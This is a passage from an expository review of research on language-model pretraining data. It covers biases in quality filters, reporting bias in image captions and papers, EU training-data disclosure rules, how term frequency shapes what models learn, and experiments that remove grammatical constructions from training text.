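The filter's scores were largely unrelated to other measures of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between articles from news sources rated high and low for factual reliability. In 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than fiction and non-fiction.

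Lucy and colleagues extended this work to ten filters and 10.3 million websites. They extracted interests, occupations and countries from site owners' "about" pages, then ran the filters on another page from each site. The Gopher rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion, compared with 19% from sites about law, and 42% of jewellery designers' pages, compared with 16% of counsellors'. Regional differences under these rules were smaller, from 26% removed for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia. Many of the fashion and shopping pages that language classifiers scored low consisted of product names and had probably relied on pictures. These classifiers could also discard English text from countries where people mix languages on one page.

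### What current filters count as quality

Developers still use classifiers that compare pages with a reference set, and filters that keep pages to which a model trained on the reference text assigns high probability. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a newer option, in which an existing language model rates pages against a written definition of quality.

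FineWeb-Edu, for example, defines quality as educational value. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, built a Romanian counterpart. They labelled 50 Romanian texts by hand, added 50 translated from FineWeb-Edu with the scores from its classifier, and used all 100 to compare several language models. They chose Google's Gemma 3 12B, used it to rate over a million more texts, and trained a much smaller model on those ratings to make scoring the whole corpus practical. They kept texts that scored at least 3.5 on a five-point scale. The contents of the resulting 6.43-billion-token corpus therefore depended on Gemma's ratings and on the 100 scores used to choose that model, only 50 of which were assigned by hand.

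Training on Romanian text filtered for educational value improved a model's scores on Romanian versions of standard tests, but the filtering also changed the mix of topics. Food and dining made up similar shares of the unfiltered Romanian and English text. Filtering raised that share in Romanian and lowered it in English, so the same definition of educational value can select different subjects depending on who applies it and to which text.

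Deas, Vente and colleagues observe in *Data Caricatures* (2025) that most developers judge a filter by whether models trained on the text it keeps do better on general benchmarks. A filter can pass this test without identifying good text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that classifier-based filters help by discarding the worst pages, and that the pages they keep do not particularly resemble the reference set of good text. The classifiers' scores also depend on irrelevant features such as length.

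### African American Language in open corpora

Many but not all Black Americans use African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. It marks some distinctions that mainstream English does not mark on the verb. "He be driving" means he drives regularly, while "he driving" usually means he is driving now. A model whose training text rarely includes the dialect has little evidence for this difference.

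Deas and colleagues used an automatic classifier to search 12 open corpora for the dialect. Its share of documents ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which has had relatively little filtering. In FineWeb-Edu, which they included as a baseline, the share was 0.0009%, or about one document in 110,000.

Even these figures may be too high. Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked 1,054 texts from C4 that the classifier had labelled as the dialect. Fewer than half had recognisable features of it, and only 23% did among the texts labelled with the highest confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. But the count also leaves out passages of dialect in documents written mostly in mainstream English.

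Much of the dialect text in C4 is a poor guide to how people speak. The annotators judged that 51% of the texts with dialect features probably did not come from a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. About 12% of the documents the classifier had labelled had phrases in common with hip hop lyrics.

Filtering accounts for part of the shortage. Judging by document counts in the versions of C4 with and without its block list, the list removed 37% of the documents labelled as African American Language but under 8% of all documents. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he driving", was the most common dialect feature before the block list was applied and much less common in the text that remained.

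Deas and colleagues then ran 16 newer filters on web texts in the dialect and in mainstream English, and 13 gave the dialect lower scores. The dialect texts were about a third shorter on average, and some filters reward length, so dialect may not explain the whole gap. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text. Most filters also gave transcripts of natural conversation higher scores than tweets or lyrics. Few such transcripts are online, so the researchers suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

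C4's block list also did badly in a more recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), which tested it and three other filters on Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Among sentences flagged by at least one of the four filters, the block list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people, and 61% of those mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, including a description of how doctors examine warts. The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, so the filters may do better on ordinary text.

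### What people don't write down

A corpus can also leave out things because people never wrote them down. Reporting bias is the gap between how common something is and how often people write about it. For example, "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe", because everyone knows that people breathe.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 bananas are yellow and 100 are green, and writers mention the colour of 2% of the yellow ones and 30% of the green ones. The text then describes 18 bananas as yellow and 30 as green. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give "green" a probability of 62.5% when a colour comes before "banana", although only 10% of bananas are green. More text from the same writers won't change this figure. Dividing each count by its reporting rate would recover the true proportions, but the text does not contain those rates.

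Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, looked for this effect in the image captions used to train vision-language models. In the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, people say as much as their listeners need and no more. The researchers therefore expected captions to omit spatial relations, counts, negation and the order of events. For example, someone captioning a photograph of animals will not usually say that the cat is on the left, count a large group, mention that there are no parrots or predict what the dog will do next.

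LAION-2B is a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web. Based on keyword searches and samples checked by hand, an estimated 0.1% of its captions express a spatial relation that is visible in the picture, 0.1% a negation, 0.2% an order of events and 1.7% a count. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of captions.

Kamath and colleagues tested whether scale would make up for this, using 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The versions differed in number of parameters and amount of training data. Neither larger models nor more data improved performance on spatial relations or the order of events. The error rate on negation stayed near 87%, worse than the 75% expected from guessing, because the models tended to ignore the word "not". Counting improved, but so slowly that matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more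 computation. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered three of the four scores and slightly raised the one for negation.

Size did help LLaVA-1.5, a model that writes answers. Its score on spatial relations rose from 38% with 7 billion parameters to 62% with 13 billion. Its training data included far more spatial language than LAION, so larger models may help once the training text contains some evidence of these relations.

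Changing the instructions to annotators made a large difference to what information their captions expressed. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions, three of them from existing datasets. The table gives the percentage of captions that expressed each kind of information.

| Kind of information | New instructions | PixMo | LLaVA-1.5 | COCO |
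|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | 44 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Negation | 52 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Counts | 39 | 43 | 38 | 23 |
| Spatial relations | 14 | 21 | 17 | 8 |

The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions called for counts and positions, and the captions written under them included more of both. Only the new instructions called for all four kinds of information, and only they produced much about the order of events. People can evidently put this information into words but usually see no reason to.

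The researchers could not afford to collect a full training set this way, so they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 26,000 examples, 39% of them involving counting. Its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after fine-tuning on the same number of examples with the usual proportion of counting. The extra counting examples came from an existing set of questions about images, so this is only indirect evidence that better captions would help.

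Scientific journals have a similar gap, because researchers rarely publish experiments that found nothing. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison of ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, which a journal agrees to publish whatever the result. Of 152 ordinary papers, 96% reported a positive result, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports. If unpublished negative results explained the whole difference, only about one negative result in 30 would appear in an ordinary paper. The real fraction may be higher, since researchers might choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt.

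A model that predicts ordinary papers well will predict success for nearly every experiment. Lee argues that models therefore overestimate the chance that a real experiment will succeed, but has not tested this. In the proposed test, models would predict the results of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from the information available when each trial began. The trials would need to have finished after the models' training data ends, because the results might otherwise be in that data.

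### Which corpora outsiders can inspect

Researchers can audit a corpus fully only if they can read it. Olmo 3 and the two Comma v0.1 models have fully public training data. Kandpal and colleagues trained the Comma models on the Common Pile, which contains 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources. Most developers cannot easily share their corpora because they do not hold the copyright. Copyright complaints have led to takedowns of the Pile, an earlier open corpus.

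The Common Pile avoids this problem by including only openly licensed and public-domain text, but this rule also shapes what the corpus contains. It has many court decisions, patents and books from before 1929, but only the small part of the web that carries a suitable licence. Transcripts of over 470,000 hours of YouTube videos also give it more speech than one might expect.

For closed models, outsiders depend on what developers disclose. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template's three parts. The first covers the developer, the model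 and the broad types of data. The second lists sources, including public and private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. The third covers how the developer respected copyright holders' limits on data mining and removed illegal content.

A developer could complete all three parts without explaining how its quality filter works or what the filter removed. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects that disclosure laws leave the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset hidden. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline", so developers may disclose more. California's AB 2013 also requires only high-level summaries, and xAI is challenging it in court, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies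 to reveal their training data?*

In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found no training-data summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers. The best, for the Swiss model family Apertus, scored 93% for transparency. Microsoft's similar but sparse document for Phi-4 scored 33%. The EU could not yet enforce its rule requiring these summaries. Since 2 August 2026 it can fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). That month the Commission used its new powers for the first time, demanding information about security, safety and copyright from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

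### From the corpus to the model

Even a complete audit shows only what is missing from the text, not what a model fails to learn. Kamath and colleagues therefore tested their models, since a keyword search can miss relevant captions and a model may need only a few examples. Models do well on colour despite reporting bias. "Yellow banana" may be a rare phrase, but yellow looks much the same on a banana as on a taxi, so a vision-language model can learn the colour and the fruit separately and combine them. "Before" is harder to learn this way, because the moment before a game looks very different from the moment before an exam.

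Some closed models from 2024 did much better than OpenCLIP on the same tests. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 98.5% of the spatial questions right but only 46.4% of the negation questions. Because its training data is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether Google collected better captions or the model learned spatial relations from few examples.

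## How often something appears in the text and whether the model learns it

An audit can show that a corpus rarely mentions something, but not how many mentions a model needs to learn it. To study this, researchers count terms in an open corpus and compare the counts with what a model trained on that corpus can do. In theory, the two should be related, because a model gains little by learning a distinction that seldom matters. The effect of frequency is hard to isolate, since frequently mentioned things often differ from rarely mentioned ones in many other ways.

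### Arithmetic terms and rare facts

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Razeghi and colleagues, which showed that the frequency of terms in the pretraining corpus strongly predicts how accurately a model reasons with numbers. A model that had fully learned to add would do equally well with common and rare numbers, so this finding suggested that the models relied partly on memory. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites two similar studies from 2023, by Mallen and colleagues and by Kandpal and colleagues, which found that the popularity of the person or thing in a factual question sharply predicted whether a model would answer correctly.

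*NanoKnow* (2026) tests the effect of frequency on nanochat, a small model trained on FineWeb-Edu. The model was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answer appeared in more than 50 relevant documents as on those whose answer appeared in one to five. But accuracy also tended to rise with frequency when the model was given outside text to consult. Remembering the answer should matter much less in that case, so questions with common answers may simply be easier.

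Frequency matters alongside model size. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references and automatically checked over 8,900 of the references. The number of parameters and the topic's presence in the training data together explained 60% of the variation in reference quality across 16 models from four families, and 74% to 94% within single families.

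### Linear representations of facts

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared counts with models' internal states, rather than with their answers as the studies above do. They started from 25 factual relations, such as a country and its capital or a person and their mother, involving 10,488 different subjects and objects. They dropped one relation, between landmarks and continents, because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. They tested two early versions of OLMo, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile.

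Merullo and colleagues wrote a program that goes through OLMo's training batches and counts a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appear in the same sequence. Ordinary search tools count terms in the documents of a finished corpus, but training software cuts those documents into sequences of fixed length, so the beginning and end of a document may fall in different sequences. The program searched about 2 trillion tokens in roughly a day on 900 processors and gave the count at each of eight checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. A sequence can mention France and Paris without stating that Paris is the capital of France, but earlier work had found co-occurrence to be a good approximation. The researchers did not have GPT-J's batches, so they counted co-occurrences within whole documents for that model.

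They then tested whether each model represented each relation linearly. Given "Miles Davis plays the", the model has an internal state s for "Miles Davis" in one of its middle layers. From this it computes a final state o, which produces the prediction "trumpet". The computation from s to o, written F, is complicated. A linear relational embedding replaces it with a much simpler one:

o ≈ βWs + b

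W = average of ∂F/∂s

b = average of F(s) − (∂F/∂s)s

The derivative ∂F/∂s is a matrix that shows how much each number in o changes after a small change to each number in s. Merullo and colleagues averaged it over eight examples of a relation, using a prompt that also contained completed examples. This average tends to be too small, so they multiplied it by a constant β, chosen separately for each relation. If the relation is linear, the same W and b should also turn the state for Cat Stevens into one that produces "guitar".

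One score, faithfulness, is how often the linear formula gives the same answer as the full model. The other, causality, is how often the formula can be used to change the model's answer, for instance by editing the state for Miles Davis so that the model predicts "guitar". The researchers mostly relied on causality, because a model early in training may give the same answer to everything, and a formula can match that answer without capturing the relation.

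Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times that a relation's subjects and objects co-occurred, compared with 0.66 for counts of subjects alone and 0.59 for objects alone. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once co-occurrences passed about 1,000 in the larger OLMo model, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo model. Relations that passed the threshold early in training already had high causality by then, so the count mattered more than the stage of training. The smallest model needed the most co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish a rule about size.

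These thresholds are averages over whole relations, so they don't mean that a fact has to appear 1,000 times in the training text for a model to learn it. A model can also answer correctly without a linear representation. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, and the relation's causality was 44%, yet the larger OLMo model named the right constellation 84% of the time when its prompt included five examples. A researcher who looked only for linear structure would have greatly underestimated the model's accuracy on this relation.

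Merullo and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict how often an object appears in the corpus from the scores of the linear formulas, the language model's accuracy, and the probability it gave to the right answer. On relations not used in training, about 70% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count. Without the scores of the linear formulas, the figure was about 30 percentage points lower.

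The method also works to some extent on a model trained on a different corpus. When the researchers fitted it on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, 65% of predictions were within a factor of ten of the true number, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. When they fitted it on GPT-J and applied it to OLMo, the figures were 49% and 41%. Individual estimates can be far off. The method estimated 5,826 mentions of Princess Diana when it used Prince William as the subject and 131 when it used Prince Harry, but the true number was 27,094. The method could give a rough picture of an undisclosed corpus, but only for models whose internal states outsiders can read.

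### Numbers, fame and the vocabulary of tests

Large numbers are rarer in text than small ones, and models tend to represent large numbers as closer together. In *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues tested whether the two are connected. They counted the whole numbers up to 10,000 in four corpora and fitted a curve in which the count of a number N is proportional to N^α, so a more negative α means that counts fall faster as numbers get larger. They then reduced the internal states of nine base models to a single line and measured how tightly each model compressed its larger numbers. Models trained on corpora with a flatter curve compressed them less, and models with less compression were better at choosing the larger of two numbers. However, the nine models were trained on only four corpora, so there are only four values of α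 to compare, and the corpora also differ in many other ways.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) gives causal evidence about another feature of number representations, patterns that repeat at regular intervals along the number line. The researchers replaced every number in 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu with one drawn at random, which preserved the overall frequency of each number but removed its connection to the surrounding text. A 300-million-parameter model trained on the result still developed the repeating patterns, so frequency alone was enough to produce them. A more informative structure, which separates numbers by their remainders, also depended on other factors, including the text around each number.

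Frequency also appears to affect which things a model rates as popular. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the Olmo 3 family. They asked two models to rate each one's popularity from 0 to 1,000 and to choose the more popular of two items. Rankings based on the larger model's choices had an average rank correlation of 0.795 with the number of mentions. Wikipedia page views had a correlation of 0.755 with the same counts.

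The researchers conclude that the models' judgments follow the corpus more closely than they follow popularity in the world. Supporting this would require correlating the judgments with Wikipedia views, but the researchers report only correlations with mentions in the corpus. Their choice of items also makes the correlations look stronger. For each type, they took the 200 least mentioned and the 200 most mentioned out of 5,000, so even a model that could only tell famous items from obscure ones would score well. The larger model's correlation fell to 0.509 within the most mentioned group and to 0.308 within the least mentioned group.

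The frequency of ordinary words also predicts scores on standard tests. Kim and colleagues, who trained identical models on different web corpora, measured how well each corpus matched a test's vocabulary with

unigram cross-entropy = −Σ Q(w) log P(w)

where Q(w) is a word's share of the test and P(w) its share of the corpus. The value is low when the corpus often uses the words that the test often uses. For their largest models, it put the three corpora in the same order as accuracy did on all eight tests they compared. The corpora contained nearly all the words in the tests and differed mainly in how often they used them.

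This still compares corpora that differ in many ways. When Kim and colleagues instead selected documents by vocabulary from a single corpus, accuracy on the target tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in cross-entropy. Even this result doesn't establish that word frequencies themselves caused the improvement, because documents that share a test's vocabulary tend to share its subjects and style.

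### The order of learning during training

If frequency affects learning, a model should learn common things earlier in training as well as better by the end. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and tracking its loss on individual tokens in a fixed set of texts. The loss on a typical token stayed high at first, dropped over a fairly short period and then levelled off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and took the midpoint of the drop as the token's learning time. Many tokens had early learning times, and progressively fewer had later ones. Adding up all the drops reproduced the smooth decline in average loss.

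Learning times were earlier for tokens that were common in the corpus, for tokens in books and general web pages rather than code, and for tokens that the model could predict from a few preceding words rather than hundreds. Frequency may therefore be a proxy for simplicity. Fitting a single S-shaped curve also finds only one main drop per token, so the method could miss smaller drops like those that Michaud and colleagues saw across model sizes.

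Very early in training, a model's predictions partly reflect how common each word is, regardless of context. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) reports that the probabilities from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model followed word frequency most closely after 128 steps, or about 268 million tokens, and less closely with more training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) found a similar order inside a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The loss was sensitive to the internal directions that encode word frequency from about step 16, while its sensitivity to most grammatical and semantic categories peaked between steps 64 and 1,000.

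Chan and colleagues show how this early reliance on frequency affects a model's answers to factual questions. Asked whether France or Brazil is larger, a model could choose the country it has seen more often, always choose the one in a certain position, or compare their areas. They used a regression to predict the model's choices from how often it had seen each country, the countries' positions and their true areas, then measured how much worse the predictions became without each factor.

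Researchers trained 163-million-parameter models on natural text plus a small share of sentences that correctly compared countries by size. When these sentences made up 0.1% of the data, the model first favoured the country mentioned more often, then the country in a particular position, and finally the larger country. With 0.01% or less, it never moved beyond favouring a position. With 1%, it went directly from favouring the country mentioned more often to favouring the larger one.

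To test whether the uneven frequencies caused the first phase, Chan and colleagues selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often. The frequency phase became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when the added comparisons were also balanced. The model also learned earlier in training to compare areas. Under natural frequencies, the model kept some bias late into training and was still more accurate when the right answer was the country mentioned more often.

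The same order appeared in the OLMo 2 models, which were trained without added comparisons. After 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor of the 32-billion-parameter model's choices in 15 of 18 types of question. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller, poorer or otherwise lesser item, where the more common name is usually wrong, so early knowledge of the answers can't fully explain the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model began to compare areas correctly at about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model at about 1 trillion. The two smaller models never learned to do so.

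### Grammatical errors that start early and last

In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), Manna, Snyder and Tabor found that later training often doesn't correct a small model's early reliance on frequency. They trained a model with Meta's OPT design on 100 million words and tested it throughout training on the 67 classes of minimal pairs in BLiMP. For each class, they compared the average perplexity of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, both early and late in training.

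The model favoured the good sentences both early and late in training in 34 classes, and switched from the bad to the good ones in nine. It never switched from the good to the bad. In the remaining 24 classes it favoured the bad sentences in both periods, although in one of these it favoured the good ones by the last few checkpoints. About a third of the classes therefore stayed wrong throughout training.

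Manna and colleagues suspect that misleading pairs of neighbouring words lead models to assign higher probabilities to some ungrammatical sentences. One class of test sentences contrasts "Patrick is irritating to talk to" with the ungrammatical "Patrick is about to talk to". In a large collection of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does, so a model that predicts each word only from the previous one will give the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability. To get it right, the model has to connect "irritating" with the missing object at the end, which is harder to learn and affects fewer predictions.

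The researchers set aside classes with very small differences or badly matched sentences, then judged by hand which way neighbouring words would push the model. Among the remaining classes, their explanation fitted 12 of the 14 that stayed wrong and all 30 that stayed right. But they made these judgments knowing the results, and had not yet tested the explanation with a model of word pairs. They also compared the total perplexity of the sentences in each class, so a few very improbable sentences could decide the outcome. The errors may not last in larger models, since GPT-2, which had much more training, did better on BLiMP overall.

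### Lower average loss, higher loss on rare words

A change that makes a model better on average can make it worse at rare words. Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, varied vocabulary size from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens while keeping the training text the same. The models had 85 million parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary. To compare the models fairly, they added up the losses on all the tokens in each word.

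The average loss fell from 3.179 to 3.136 nats as the vocabulary grew. The improvement came from the 2,500 most common words, which make up about three quarters of the text. Their loss fell by about 0.1 nats each. For the 20,000 rarest words, the loss rose from 11.18 to 13.40 nats, equivalent to giving the correct word about a ninth of its former probability. These words are so rare that the increase hardly affects the average.

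Adding tokens could do little to simplify common words, because the smallest vocabulary already had a single token for nearly all of them. Most of the added tokens were rare. A model with a small vocabulary builds an unusual word from pieces that also appear in other words, so it can use what it has learned about those pieces. A larger vocabulary may give the word its own token, which the model encounters only when that word appears. Adding parameters doesn't have the same drawback. Between the 160-million and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models, the loss on common words fell from 4.48 to 3.38 nats, and the loss on rare words did not rise.

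Average loss can also stay low while a model forgets facts. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes continued pretraining of models on documents containing updated facts. In one run of 100 passes over the documents, perplexity fell and then levelled off, while recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. How often the corpus mentioned an entity was the best predictor of whether a model learned or kept an updated fact about it. Models learned facts about common entities but soon lost them, and they barely learned facts about rare ones.

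### Other differences between common and rare things

Most of this evidence is correlational, and frequency can be correlated with the right answer. Chan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithm of a country's area and the logarithm of its number of mentions, so a model that always chose the more frequently mentioned country would often be right about which is larger. In other tests, preferring the more common option can lead to wrong answers. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) notes that the correct option in a multiple-choice question is often less popular than the wrong ones, and that popularity is confounded with the question's difficulty and how plausible the options look.

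Common words also tend to appear in short, familiar phrases, and this simplicity may be why a model learns them early. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) tries to hold frequency fixed by comparing contexts for which the model had seen similar examples about equally often. Contexts with many plausible continuations were harder to learn than those with few. The researchers had to estimate both frequency and ambiguity from a larger model, because almost any context longer than a few tokens is too rare to count directly.

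A common fact also tends to appear in more varied contexts. A thousand different sentences about a town give a model more information than a thousand copies of one sentence, but a simple count is the same for both. *Facts in Stats* (2025) varied the number of contexts in artificial text. Too little variety made it hard for models to separate a fact from its wording, and too much slowed learning. Models therefore recalled facts best with moderate variety after a short period of training, while more variety helped when training lasted longer.

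The age of a topic probably also matters, although none of these studies isolates its effect. People have had decades to explain an old event in encyclopedias, textbooks and quizzes, while a recent one may appear only in similar news reports. If a model knows more about the old event, the reason could be the number of mentions, their variety or the quality of the explanations. One could test this by matching old and new topics on number of mentions and comparing how well a model knows them.

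Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, show that such confounding can reverse a trend. They trained models on strings of symbols generated by artificial random processes, which let them calculate exactly how well a model had learned each symbol. In one version, they compared the models' errors with how often a symbol happened to appear. In the other, they forced the process to produce the symbol a chosen number of times.

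When the researchers set the count, more occurrences led to smaller errors. When they left the count to chance, errors rose with the number of occurrences until about 250, then fell. The processes that rarely produced a symbol happened to be easier to learn. From the second result alone, one might have concluded that seeing a symbol more often makes it harder to learn.

Sometimes there is no clear correlation with frequency. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real names in 100 documents with invented ones and measured how much worse a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model became at answering questions about them. If the model was drawing on its memory of the names, the drop should have been larger for names that were common in the training text. The correlation was −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.03. But the researchers averaged the counts of all the names in a document, which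 could hide the effect of one important name.

Changing the training text gives stronger evidence than comparing counts, but it is hard to change frequency alone. When Chan and colleagues balanced the mentions of countries, they had to leave out many passages about American politics and include more about places such as Madagascar. This changed the subjects their models saw as well as the frequencies, and the researchers could not fully separate the two effects.

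## Experiments that remove grammatical evidence from the training text

In filtered-corpus training, researchers delete examples of a grammatical construction from the training text, train a new model on the rest and test whether it still learns the construction. This gives causal evidence about what text a model needs to draw a distinction. Removing a rare construction changes the training text much less than balancing mentions of countries does, because even 100 million words may contain only a few thousand examples of the construction.

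### How the method works

The researcher first chooses a construction and a set of minimal pairs that test it. A program then finds the sentences that contain the construction, usually from their parts of speech or an automatic analysis of their structure. The researcher deletes these sentences and trains a model from scratch on the remaining text, often adding other text to keep the amount of training the same. The researcher then tests this model and one trained on the full corpus on the same minimal pairs. Some researchers also train a control model on a corpus after deleting a similar amount of text at random.

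Filtering changes only the training text and keeps the construction and the test the same, unlike a comparison of counts. If the filtered model does worse than the control, removing the sentences caused the drop. If it still passes, it must have learned from other text, since it cannot have memorised examples it never saw. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) also makes this last point.

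Examples of the construction itself are direct evidence. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba, Oseki and colleagues, 2024) defines indirect evidence as text from which a learner has to infer what is grammatical.

The method requires a filter that can find the direct evidence in the training text. A filter cannot use word patterns to identify scenes in which a friend says "It's fine" but is hurt. Classifiers can find some toxic or hazardous text, but the cleanest experiments concern grammar.

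### Rare constructions learned from common ones

Phrases such as "a beautiful five days" are unusual because "a" comes before a plural noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) found 2,448 of these phrases, about 0.02% of utterances, in BabyLM, a corpus of 100 million words designed to be closer in size to what a person hears while growing up. They tested whether a model scored each good phrase above four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". The scores were probabilities adjusted for word frequency.

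Models trained on the full corpus got about 70% of items right, and models trained without the phrases got 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25% by treating the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. A model that ranked the five versions at random would put the good one first 20% of the time, but 47% is well above either figure.

To find out which sentences the models had learned this from, the researchers removed phrases such as "a few days" and sentences such as "Five miles is a long way to go", both of which treat several things as one unit. Models trained without these or the original phrases gave the unseen phrases 36.5% less probability on average. Removing a much larger amount of text at random lowered the probability less. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, although they look more like the original phrases.

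Direct examples also helped more when they were varied. Models trained on 1,224 phrases with a wide range of words mostly gave new phrases higher scores than models trained on as many phrases with a narrow range of words.

In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) applied the method to many constructions. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, and both did surprisingly well on grammar without direct evidence. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* that for some constructions, including passives, the filter removed only examples containing the words used in the test. Those results show that a model can extend a familiar construction to new words, but not that it can learn a construction without examples of it.

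*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that Oba and colleagues inserted invented words into sentences instead of deleting text. Their models learned from direct evidence, in which the invented word came right before "loves herself", but did not generalise from sentences in which a phrase separated the two. Indirect evidence may have helped with "a beautiful five days" but not here because that phrase puts familiar words in an unusual order, whereas these models had to learn about a particular new word.

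### Form without meaning

A model can learn where a phrase may appear without learning what it implies. "I couldn't lift the red crate, let alone the blue crate" implies that the blue crate is heavier. "Let alone" also has grammatical restrictions that "and" lacks, such as usually needing a negative, so the sentence sounds wrong if "couldn't" becomes "could". Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Let Alone*, tested both kinds of knowledge in models trained on BabyLM, where "let alone" occurs fewer than 300 times.

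For each restriction, the researchers measured whether breaking it hurt the sentence with "let alone" more than the same sentence with "and". A model had to pass with the colours in both orders, so they put chance at 25%. The models scored 98.6% on the need for a negative, and 96.5% and 88.1% on two other restrictions.

To test meaning, the researchers added a second sentence identifying one crate as heavier, and compared the probabilities of the right and wrong versions. The models scored 4.9%. A model that always gave one colour the higher probability would get one order right and the other wrong, and so fail every item, which may be why the score fell below chance. GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, got 94% right when asked directly, so the questions have clear answers.

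Filtering out phrases hardly affected the grammatical results. After the researchers deleted "let alone" and three similar phrases, such as "much less", all three scores were about 92% or higher. After they also deleted "more than" and "less than", the scores were still about 85% or higher. But when they deleted every sentence containing "let", or every sentence containing "alone", two of the three scores fell below 6%. Scivetti and colleagues infer that the models used what they had learned about these words in other contexts. A simpler reading is that a model cannot apply a rule about a word it has never seen.

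Next-token prediction may explain the gap between form and meaning. The grammar of "let alone" affects the neighbouring tokens every time the phrase appears. Knowing its meaning reduces the loss mainly when the text goes on to say which of the two things is heavier or more expensive, and that may hardly ever happen in 300 occurrences.

### Learning what not to say

Children sometimes say things like "Mom laughed the baby" and later stop, although adults rarely correct their grammar. Linguists have two explanations. According to preemption, children learn to avoid this phrasing because they hear "Mom made the baby laugh" in situations where the first phrasing would have fitted. According to entrenchment, every use of "laugh", including "The baby laughed", counts as evidence against the phrasing they never hear. The explanations are hard to separate in people because every preempting sentence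 also uses the verb, and nobody has a full record of what a child heard.

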